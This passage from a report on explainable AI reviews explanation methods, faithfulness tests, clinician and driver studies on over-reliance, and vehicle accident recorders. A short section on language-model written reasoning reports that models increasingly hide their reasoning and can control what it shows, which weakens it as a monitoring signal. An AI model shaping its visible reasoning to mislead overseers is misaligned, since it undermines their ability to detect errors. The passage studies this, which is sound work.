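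Comparing patients introduces another error. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor reading a plot of Shapley values for age from a heart-disease model. The values are negative at 43 and about zero at 53, so the doctor concludes that a 43-year-old patient would get a higher score if he were ten years older. In one of the paper's examples, the plot rose with age, but the patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers increased only his age. Changing his age had also changed the contributions of other inputs, which a plot for age alone does not show.

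### How counterfactuals are found

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. The software searches for a new case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x but falls on the other side of the decision threshold t:

minimise distance(x, x′), where f(x) ≥ t and f(x′) < t

Suppose the ward in the sepsis example sets its alert at 30%. The patient with both signs scores 34%, so the alert goes off. With a normal heart rate the score would have been 20%, and with normal lactate 14%. Either change would have prevented the alert, and which one the nurse sees depends on how the developer chose to compare the size of a change in heart rate with the size of a change in lactate. Neither change is treatment advice, since a drug that slows the heart would stop the alert but leave the infection untreated.

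A counterfactual can also be correct for the exact case it describes but wrong for similar ones. Günther and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She assumes that $15,000 would be fine too, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model, neither assumption has to be true. They prove that a counterfactual gives a person no reliable information about the model unless it holds across some region around the suggested case or around the person's own case.

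### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Heat maps often look convincing because they follow the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues devised a test that does not rely on how a map looks. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. After each step, they redrew the heat map and measured how similar it was to the original. Random weights contain nothing the network had learned, so the map should change a great deal.

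The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Two popular variants, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps however much of the network the researchers had destroyed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds, but the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero once the researchers took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. Someone judging by eye would have missed this. The researchers also found that an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model, produced images strikingly similar to some of the heat maps.

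In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until each had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. The medical equivalent would be a method that draws the same map whether the network was trained on CT scans with correct diagnoses or with randomly assigned ones.

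Passing these tests rules out only one kind of failure. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed once the images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Such images improve the test because the right answer is known in advance. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the original weight test on an image model designed to be interpretable, and the model's maps changed substantially, as they should.

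Another test is to remove the inputs listed as important in an explanation and run the model again. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall further than when the same number of inputs are removed at random. In the sepsis example, removing lactate lowers the score by 20 points and removing heart rate lowers it by 14, which matches the order of their Shapley values.

The removal test can mislead when two inputs carry the same information. A model might give 34% if either or both of two signs are present and 10% if neither is. For a patient with both signs, each has a Shapley value of 12 percentage points, but removing either one alone changes nothing. A tester who removed only one sign at a time would wrongly call the explanation false, so it is better to remove inputs in groups as well. With images, covering part of a lung with a black square produces a picture unlike anything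 in the training data, so the score may change because of the square and not because of the missing tissue.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Doctors often judge a heat map by whether it marks the place they would have looked. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven heat-map methods this way on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to show how closely experts agree. The study measured overlap, which is the area that both outlines cover divided by the area that either covers. It also counted "hits", cases in which the hottest point of the map fell inside the reference outline.

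Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods but was still worse than the second group of radiologists. Its overlap was 26.6% lower on average, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. For tubes, wires and other devices, the network scored about 97% on ranking accuracy, yet Grad-CAM's hottest point landed on the device in only 36% of cases. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, where its overlap was 56.1% higher.

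Wienholt and colleagues repeated the comparison with their model, which analyses separate squares of the image. Its hit rate averaged 48.5%, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 81.4% for a radiologist. However, where both the network and the reference marked something, Grad-CAM's outlines overlapped the reference better.

Some developers report much closer agreement. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 72% on 912 lung scans, and *HybridCATNet* reports 81% for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The results may not conflict with those of Saporta and colleagues, because both systems look for a single disease, whereas Saporta and colleagues included small, scattered and irregular findings, for which Grad-CAM did worst.

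None of these figures measures faithfulness, as Wienholt and colleagues show with a thought experiment. In it, every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter R, every X-ray without one carries an L, and a network learns to tell them apart by the letter. A faithful heat map would highlight the letter and score zero against the radiologists' outlines, while a useless method that coloured bones at random would score higher because it would sometimes hit the fracture.

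Other researchers have found networks that detected pneumonia or COVID-19 partly from the markers on the film. In one of Wienholt and colleagues' own cases, the network wrongly reported a collapsed lung, and all four heat-map methods highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. A heat map that disagrees with the radiologist can therefore be the most valuable kind, because it may reveal that the network has learned the wrong thing. Saporta and colleagues also say that poor agreement between heat maps and radiologists could come from either the network or the heat map.

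Many studies nevertheless rely on expert approval. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* reviewed 193 studies, of which 53% checked their explanations mainly by asking doctors whether they made sense. About 5% used numerical measures, and most of those measured the quality of the predictions rather than the explanations. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found no study that had fully tested with clinicians whether SHAP or similar explanations were accurate and useful.

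A supplier who reports that an explanation method "passed testing" should name the test. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) says that no standard format exists for documenting the measures used in such tests, and proposes one. Researchers would state which property a measure is meant to capture and whether the evidence comes from a calculation, ordinary users or experts doing their real work.

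### Whether an explanation can justify a decision about one patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to give clinicians the trust, openness or protection from bias that people expect of them for decisions about a single patient. A heat map over the lower left lung does not show whether the network responded to an infection, the edge of the heart or a fault in the image. The clinician has to guess, and will often assume that the network responded to what a doctor would have seen, so the map can be equally reassuring whether the network is right or wrong. The paper concludes that thorough validation on patients from the developer's hospital and from other hospitals is a more direct way to establish that a system is safe.

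Babic and colleagues take a similar view. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works.

Epic's sepsis model supports the case for validation. Researchers at Michigan compared its alerts with what happened to patients and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. They didn't need an explanation of any single score to find this. A hospital that relied on plausible reasons shown beside each alert might never have noticed the missed cases.

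Explanations can help catch errors that validation misses. If validation shows that 13% of a system's alerts are right on average, a nurse still has to work out whether the alert for her patient is one of them. A list of the inputs might show her that the alert rests on a blood test from the wrong patient. Validation can also miss a shortcut that works at both the training hospital and the test hospital, such as relying on letters that both print on their X-ray films. Rudin thinks that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed one such shortcut, in a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays.

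The argument also has much less force against interpretable models. A doctor who can follow the whole calculation doesn't have to guess how the model reached its result, and can see what it leaves out. A doctor who knows that a risk score ignores recent chemotherapy can allow for the treatment, but with a black box it is hard to know how much to adjust. Patients may have different needs from doctors. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

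Ethicists disagree about whether clinical AI must be explainable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviewed 44 papers, of which 17 considered explainability a general requirement and 27 did not, though many of the 27 made exceptions for particular circumstances. A common argument against a general requirement is that medicine already accepts opaque judgements from doctors, so rejecting them from software would be a double standard. But a colleague can question a doctor about an unusual case, which isn't possible with a heat map.

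Ghassemi and colleagues are right that a post-hoc explanation should not be the reason a hospital trusts a system or a doctor follows one of its results. Explanations are still useful for finding faults, where a misleading one wastes a few hours of a developer's time but doesn't harm a patient. A hospital that wants to show explanations at the bedside would need evidence that they are faithful to how the system works, and separate evidence that staff make better decisions with them.

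### Written reasoning from language models

Large language models can write out a series of steps before giving an answer. This text is part of the computation, because each new word depends on the words before it, but for each word the network also performs a great many calculations that the text does not show. The steps are therefore an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, though readers naturally take them for a full one.

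Recent evidence suggests that the written steps are becoming a less complete guide to how a model reaches its answers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute still considers visible reasoning useful because other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

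This makes the text more useful to a hospital or control room as a warning than as reassurance. Staff have good reason to distrust an answer if the steps refer to another patient's blood test, but even when the steps look sensible, the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

The final draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international document on explainability, distinguishes between a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, and a justification, which gives information sufficient to choose that decision whether or not the system used it (ISO/IEC, 2025). Suppose a language model recommends an antibiotic and cites the patient's fever. If it makes the same recommendation after someone deletes the fever from the record, the fever may be a sound justification without having been the rationale. Under the draft's definition, an explanation can express either one, so a buyer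 who asks only for "an explanation" could receive reasons that had no effect on the result.

### What developers should state about an explanation

ISO and the IEC published the technical specification TS 6254 in September 2025. It helps developers choose among explanation methods but does not endorse one. According to ISO/IEC, it classifies explanations by the expertise of the audience, the scope, completeness and depth of the information, its form, and the technical method that produced them. It also covers how to evaluate the explanation component before release, and an annex deals with over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. A developer can use these categories to state, for instance, that an explanation is for ward nurses, covers one alert, comes from a post-hoc method and leaves out interactions between inputs.

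*From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a guide to writing explainability requirements, says that each requirement should specify who needs the explanation, in what context, in what form and detail, and how someone will verify it. Vehicle certifiers also have to decide how to verify explanations. According to *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, 2026), vehicle safety standards describe the required outcome without prescribing a method.

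The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in October 2026 go further, because each card accompanies a single explanation and includes the result of a check. The provider, who has access to the model, tests how far the explanation holds and states this in plain language. Their sample card, which uses old data, advises a rejected loan applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger sum, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. A change in job or number of dependants could also alter the decision.

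Their card for doctors covers Shapley values. For each input, such as age, the software takes the 50 most similar patients, changes each one's age, and records the largest and smallest effects on the prediction. It draws these limits as dotted lines around the plot. The doctor should read the plot as showing roughly how age affects the prediction only if the lines are close together.

If each Shapley value of a model with d inputs depends almost entirely on its own input, leaving an average unexplained variance of at most ε, then a sum of one-input effects approximates the model with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows, and with 20 inputs the limit is 400ε. It also applies only to patients similar to the one in question.

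A card for the two-sign sepsis alert might look like this:

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Result | Estimated risk 34%; this ward's alert threshold is 30% |
| Contributions | High lactate 15 points and fast heart rate 9, compared with a patient who has neither sign |
| Interaction | 10 of the 24 points appear only because both signs are present |
| Nearest change | With a normal heart rate, the estimate would be 20% and there would be no alert |
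| Conclusion to avoid | Slowing the heart or lowering the lactate does not treat an infection |
| Where this holds | The range of other measurements over which these figures barely change |
| Checks | Results of the weight and removal tests for this version of the model |

The last entry adds to what Günther and colleagues propose. They think cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI Act and help deployers answer people who ask for an explanation under Article 86. No harmonised standard requires cards yet, and each method and use needs its own design. Software can fill in the text from a template, so most of the effort goes into running the extra checks.

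Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards on users, and they admit that the one for Shapley values is rather technical. A nurse with a dozen patients is unlikely to study a card like that. A provider could give the full card to the hospital's safety committee and put only the result, the main inputs and the conclusion staff should not draw on the ward screen. When the checks show that an explanation is unreliable for a particular patient, the screen should show a notice of this instead of the explanation.

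## Testing whether explanations help clinicians, drivers and operators

An explanation can match what the model computed without helping a nurse recognise a false alert. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it, including in cases where the AI is wrong.

### How to run a test

A hospital, carmaker or grid company could run a test like this:

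1. Collect cases with known right answers, and make sure the AI is wrong on a planned share of them.
2. Assign people at random to decide alone, with the AI's output, or with the output plus an explanation.
3. Give everyone who sees the output the same AI answers, so that only the explanation differs.
4. Record each decision and the time it took.
5. Count the results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong.

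Over-reliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is correct. Suppose clinicians make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is wrong on 20 of them, and they follow 14 of the wrong answers. Over-reliance is 14/20, or 70%. If they also follow 76 of the 80 correct answers, they agree with the AI 90% of the time, and a supplier could present that figure as evidence of well-placed trust. The table adds two invented explanations to this example.

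| Display | Correct answers followed, of 80 | Wrong answers followed, of 20 | Overall agreement | Over-reliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 76 | 14 | 90% | 70% | 82% |
| Output with explanation A | 79 | 17 | 96% | 85% | 82% |
| Output with explanation B | 70 | 4 | 74% | 20% | 86% |

Explanation A makes people agree with the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong, so accuracy stays the same while over-reliance grows. With explanation B, people agree with the AI least and make the best decisions. A hospital would still have to check which errors remain, because clinicians using B reject ten correct answers, and rejecting a correct sepsis alert can lead to a patient's death.

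A comparison group that decides without AI matters because people also make mistakes on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's top suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion, and 38.8% of the time if the assistant ran hidden in the background. The AI was therefore responsible for at most the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant in so small a study. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the doctors' top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

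A fourth group can show whether the content of an explanation matters. Without telling the physicians, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons for an AI's suggested insulin doses, so that contributions were attributed to the wrong patient facts. If shuffled reasons improve decisions or confidence as much as real ones, the benefit comes from reassurance.

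Asking people whether an explanation helped is no substitute for testing how it affects their decisions. *Care to Explain* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) found that the type of explanation changed physicians' accuracy in reading chest X-rays and their trust in the AI, even when they were unaware of the effect. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses as participants, found that they trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four layouts on 22 general practitioners. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, but no layout made them significantly more accurate. Their accuracy was above 95% even when the AI was less reliable, which left little room for improvement,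 and the study had no group without an explanation.

### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

The US exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for its advice will notice when the advice is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested that assumption in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023.

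Researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases had no AI estimates. Six more had them, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the estimates, and the other 231 saw the estimates alone.

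Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good. Heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the lost points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +7.2, and the researchers concluded that the maps did not mitigate the harm. The interval is wide enough to allow for a useful benefit, but it rules out heat maps largely solving the problem. With the standard model, the extra 1.5 points with heat maps may be chance, because the two confidence intervals overlap so much.

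In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account by Malcom and Smith, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Some maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the coloured area was bone, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut to pneumonia. A sentence stating that the model gives everyone over 80 a high score would be much easier to reject, though the study did not test one.

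### Simple models and unusual cases

The biased model was a black box with a heat map added. An interpretable model might do better, because people can see the whole calculation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

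In the first experiment, some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. Some people were given a version with two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others were given one with eight. The two versions made identical predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers had included this apartment to test whether people would follow a bad prediction.

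People who saw the two-input formula predicted the model's output best. But on ordinary apartments they were no more likely to follow the model than people with the eight-input black box, even though following it would have improved their estimates. On the trap apartment, people who could see a formula corrected the model less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

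The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and those with the formula no longer did significantly worse than those without it. Among participants who didn't get the message, the formula again made errors harder to catch.

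The participants were online workers paid up to $2.50 to price apartments, and a doctor who knows the subject may read a formula differently. The experiments also offer some support for interpretable models, because the researchers could invent the trap only by reading the formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. A visible formula may therefore be more useful to a developer or certifier who has time to look for weaknesses than to someone making one decision after another.

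### Trials in which explanations helped

Clinical results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. These are counts of studies, so they give small trials the same weight as large ones and don't provide an average effect.

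*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heat map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heat map brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

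Heat maps did help in a study by Senoner and colleagues, described in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with the maps than with the AI's output alone. Finding a lesion is mostly a matter of locating it, and a radiologist can look at the highlighted spot and judge whether anything is there. In Jabbour's study, clinicians had to work out why a patient could not breathe, and a location was much less informative for that.

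Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a system that explained its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. It named a recognised visual sign of melanoma or of a harmless mole and marked where the sign appeared. The average score of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each dermatologist diagnosed the same 16 images twice, first without explanations and then with them, so some of the gain could come from a second look. The researchers think this unlikely, because doctors remember medical images poorly. An earlier study by some of the same team found no significant gain. The system in that study displayed every reason it produced, including doubtful ones, whereas the new version showed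 only the most confident.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists diagnose more accurately when a language model explains its diagnosis. The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

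Part of that advantage came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it gave only the diagnosis. The steps still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But they had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, although this also removed many informative cases.

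The steps did not clearly help the radiologists catch errors either. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the steps and 25% to 31% with the plain diagnosis. They did worse with the list of five, following a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth. The trial is therefore good evidence against presenting such lists as they stand, and weaker evidence for adding written reasoning.

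### Experience and training offer limited protection

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports a test of it by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

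| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers got more than half of the affected mammograms wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which general training in AI did not prevent physicians from being misled by incorrect suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Those in the group whose suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower. The course may have reduced the effect of the errors,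 but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Experience with a tool may not quickly correct clinicians' misplaced trust in it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some simulated patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Physicians then treated patients and saw who recovered. The classification made no difference to recovery, but the physicians kept giving the treatment more often to the "sensitive" patients and judged it more effective for them. This happened even in an experiment where the treatment had no effect on anyone.

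Clinicians don't always over-rely on AI. In Küper and colleagues' study of 223 dermatologists, participants mostly kept to their own judgement. A hospital with doctors like these would need to worry about them ignoring good advice, and a display designed to make them more sceptical could do harm.

### Displays and spoken reasons in vehicles

The driver of a partly automated car may have only seconds to take over. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator, where an automated car drove through snow. One group had a display that continuously showed the uncertainty about whether the car could keep driving itself. These drivers took control faster when they needed to, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, and the researchers considered this lower trust a better match for the car's actual abilities.

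Wording also matters, as Koo and colleagues found in a 2015 simulator study of spoken messages played before automatic braking. A message that only described the action, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. A message that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", led to better driving, and drivers preferred it. Giving both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, so the message drivers preferred was not the safest one.

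In a 2019 simulator study by Du and colleagues, 32 participants trusted and liked an automated car more when it explained an action beforehand than when it explained afterwards. Their anxiety and workload did not differ. The added trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it.

Of these three experiments, Helldin's comes closest to testing error detection, because it required drivers to recognise the limits of the automation. A fuller test would include confident explanations that are false. For example, a car might announce that a school bus is about to leave while the stop arm is still out, and the researchers would measure how many drivers brake and how quickly. Passengers in a driverless taxi cannot take over, so researchers would instead test any staff who supervise it remotely.

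### Explanations in control rooms

Grid operators usually have more time than drivers, and they often choose between plans. Mercado and colleagues studied a similar task in 2016, in which participants directed a simulated fleet of unmanned vehicles. Software ranked two plans for each mission. Its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions. When the display added the software's reasoning, and then its predictions and their uncertainty, participants performed better without a heavier workload.

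The participants had information that the software lacked, so they could see from its reasoning what it had overlooked. This principle is useful for the grid, but results from people directing simulated vehicles are not evidence about professional grid operators. TenneT's published evaluation of GridOptions examined user experience, but operators can find a tool pleasant and clear and still follow its mistaken recommendations.

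TenneT could use records of past days to test operators for over-reliance. On 6 days out of 30, say, the researchers would insert a plan that overloads a line if one grid element fails. Some operators would work alone, some would see the shortlist of plans, and some would also see the expected load on each line for every hour. The researchers would count the bad plans operators accepted, the good plans they rejected and the minutes they spent.

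The result would depend on the kind of error they plant. An hourly display may reveal that the tool has overlooked planned maintenance the operator knows about. But if the tool uses an outdated limit for a line, the display will use the same limit and every hour will look safe. To catch this error, the operator would need an independent source, such as a live measurement or a second calculation.

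### Design choices that recur in the successes

Warnings about uncertainty and unusual cases have the most consistent support. The uncertainty display helped drivers, and the red message helped people pricing apartments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists confidence signals among the features of systems that clinicians trusted to about the right degree. Evidence from medicine is still limited, as Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of showing certainty. One reported better diagnoses overall but worse performance when the AI indicated high certainty. Warning of uncertainty therefore seems safer than signaling high confidence. For the sepsis alert, "no reliable score yet" is such a warning, and a nurse can act on it without studying a formula.

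The successful explanations were also short and specific to the case, and experts could check them. Radiologists could look at the marked spot, and dermatologists for the named sign. In the comparison that Jackson and colleagues cite, explanations of a single patient's result improved performance more than general descriptions of the model. In the studies covered by *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reassuring explanations and time pressure sometimes accompanied over-reliance.

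Researchers disagree about whether people should see an AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of matching faces, points to preliminary evidence that people over-rely less on the AI if they decide first. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this. Yet one study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. These findings could both be true, because if the AI is usually more accurate than the clinician, early advice can raise average performance while making the remaining errors harder to catch. A hospital should measure both error rates before choosing the order, and could reasonably ask for an independent judgement first where a missed error would have severe consequences.

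Training should probably include practice on the tool's mistakes, since a general course left physicians vulnerable to AI errors. Telling clinicians when they were right to follow or reject the AI is a natural next step, but Jackson and colleagues found no study that had tried it. Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance measured on the finished screen would be more convincing evidence of the human oversight that the AI Act requires than a paragraph in the manual warning staff to be careful.

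### What vignettes and simulators leave out

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians' decisions over time. Twelve used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had chosen.

A vignette puts the relevant facts on one page for a clinician who has no other patients waiting. On a real ward, a nurse might get the fifth false sepsis alert of a shift while doing something else, and ignore both the alert and its explanation. A laboratory study of over-reliance cannot measure this fatigue. Vignettes can also leave out information that would protect a patient. Chanda and colleagues point out that their dermatologists had no patient histories, and that their images came only from moles suspicious enough for a biopsy, whereas most moles in a clinic are plainly harmless.

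Tests also contain many more errors than a good product should make. Half of the AI estimates in Jabbour's study came from a biased model, and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. Researchers need enough errors to analyse, but people who meet one error in 200 cases may check less carefully than people who meet one in three. On the other hand, participants may take less care in a laboratory than they would with a patient, because nobody is hurt when they follow a wrong answer. These differences make laboratory rates poor predictors of the rates on a particular ward, although comparisons between displays are more likely to hold there.

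The language-model trials have also dated quickly, because they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes of the kind those physicians faced, but the remaining mistakes may be more plausible and harder to notice.

Because a hospital can't plant wrong advice in a living patient's record, it could load past patients into a training copy of the record system, include known AI errors, and test nurses during an ordinary shift. This would be closer to real work than a survey. In live use, it could take a small random sample of non-urgent cases and ask clinicians to enter their own judgement before seeing the AI's score, then compare both with the eventual diagnosis. Repeating this after six months would show whether staff had learned when to doubt the tool or had stopped checking it.

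## Recording decisions so that an accident can be reconstructed

Some errors will reach patients and road users however carefully a provider tests its displays. After an injury, an investigator has to work out what happened from the system's records. Engineers choose what goes into those records years earlier, without knowing what the accident will be.

### What an investigator needs

If an automated car stopped behind a school bus and then drove past it while the stop arm was still out, an investigator would want six kinds of record.

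| Record | In this case | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera images and other sensor readings | Nobody can tell whether the cameras had a clear view of the stop arm |
| Software version | The driving software and map in use that day | Engineers may test a newer version that no longer has the fault |
| Internal decisions | "Stop arm detected"; "bus about to leave" | A failure to detect the arm looks the same as a wrong prediction |
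| Outputs | Commands to the brakes, steering and motor | A bad decision looks the same as a good one that the brakes failed to carry out |
| Human actions | A remote worker's message telling the car to proceed | The software may get the blame for a person's mistake, or the reverse |
| Synchronised time | One clock for every record above | The order of events is uncertain, and so is cause and effect |

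A small clock error can reverse the recorded order of events. If the remote worker's computer runs two seconds slow, a message sent one second after the car moved off will appear to have been sent one second before. Hospitals have a similar problem with blood tests. A nurse draws the sample at one time, the laboratory reports the result at another, and the sepsis model receives it later still. Only the last of these times shows when the model had the result.

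A version number is useful only if the provider has kept that version and can still run it. With that version and the exact inputs, engineers can replay the event and change one thing at a time.

Winfield and colleagues treat recording the events around an accident as the basic requirement and recording the system's internal decisions as the ideal. The levels for investigators in IEEE 7001 follow the same order. Recorders in ordinary cars meet only part of the basic requirement.

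### The event data recorder

Most modern cars have an event data recorder (EDR), usually inside the computer that controls the airbags. American rules do not oblige carmakers to fit one, but they set minimum contents for any that are fitted. It works like this:

1. While the car is running, the computer holds the last few seconds of speed, accelerator and brake readings, and new readings replace old ones.
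2. An impact that changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds triggers the recorder. So does the firing of an airbag.
3. The recorder saves the five seconds before the impact, at two readings a second. It adds the change in speed during the crash, seat-belt use and the timing of the airbags.
4. If a frontal airbag fired, the recorder locks the record so that a later event cannot overwrite it.
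5. An investigator reads the data with a tool that the carmaker must make commercially available.

A five-second recording of speed, accelerator and brake contains only 33 numbers. A rule that NHTSA issued in December 2024 extends the recording to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, for cars built later in the decade.

The trigger works better for collisions between cars than for collisions with pedestrians. If a car weighing 1,800 kg hits a person weighing 70 kg at 40 km/h and carries them along, the car slows by about 1.5 km/h, far below the threshold. UN Regulation 160, which governs these recorders in Europe, partly deals with this by adding a trigger for when pedestrian protection, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates, but a car without such equipment may still record nothing.

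An EDR also does not record what an automated system perceived or decided. Engineers designed it for studying crashes in which a person was driving.

### The storage system under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself along a motorway while the driver stays ready to take over. The regulation has applied since January 2021 and requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), mainly to establish whether the person or the system was driving.

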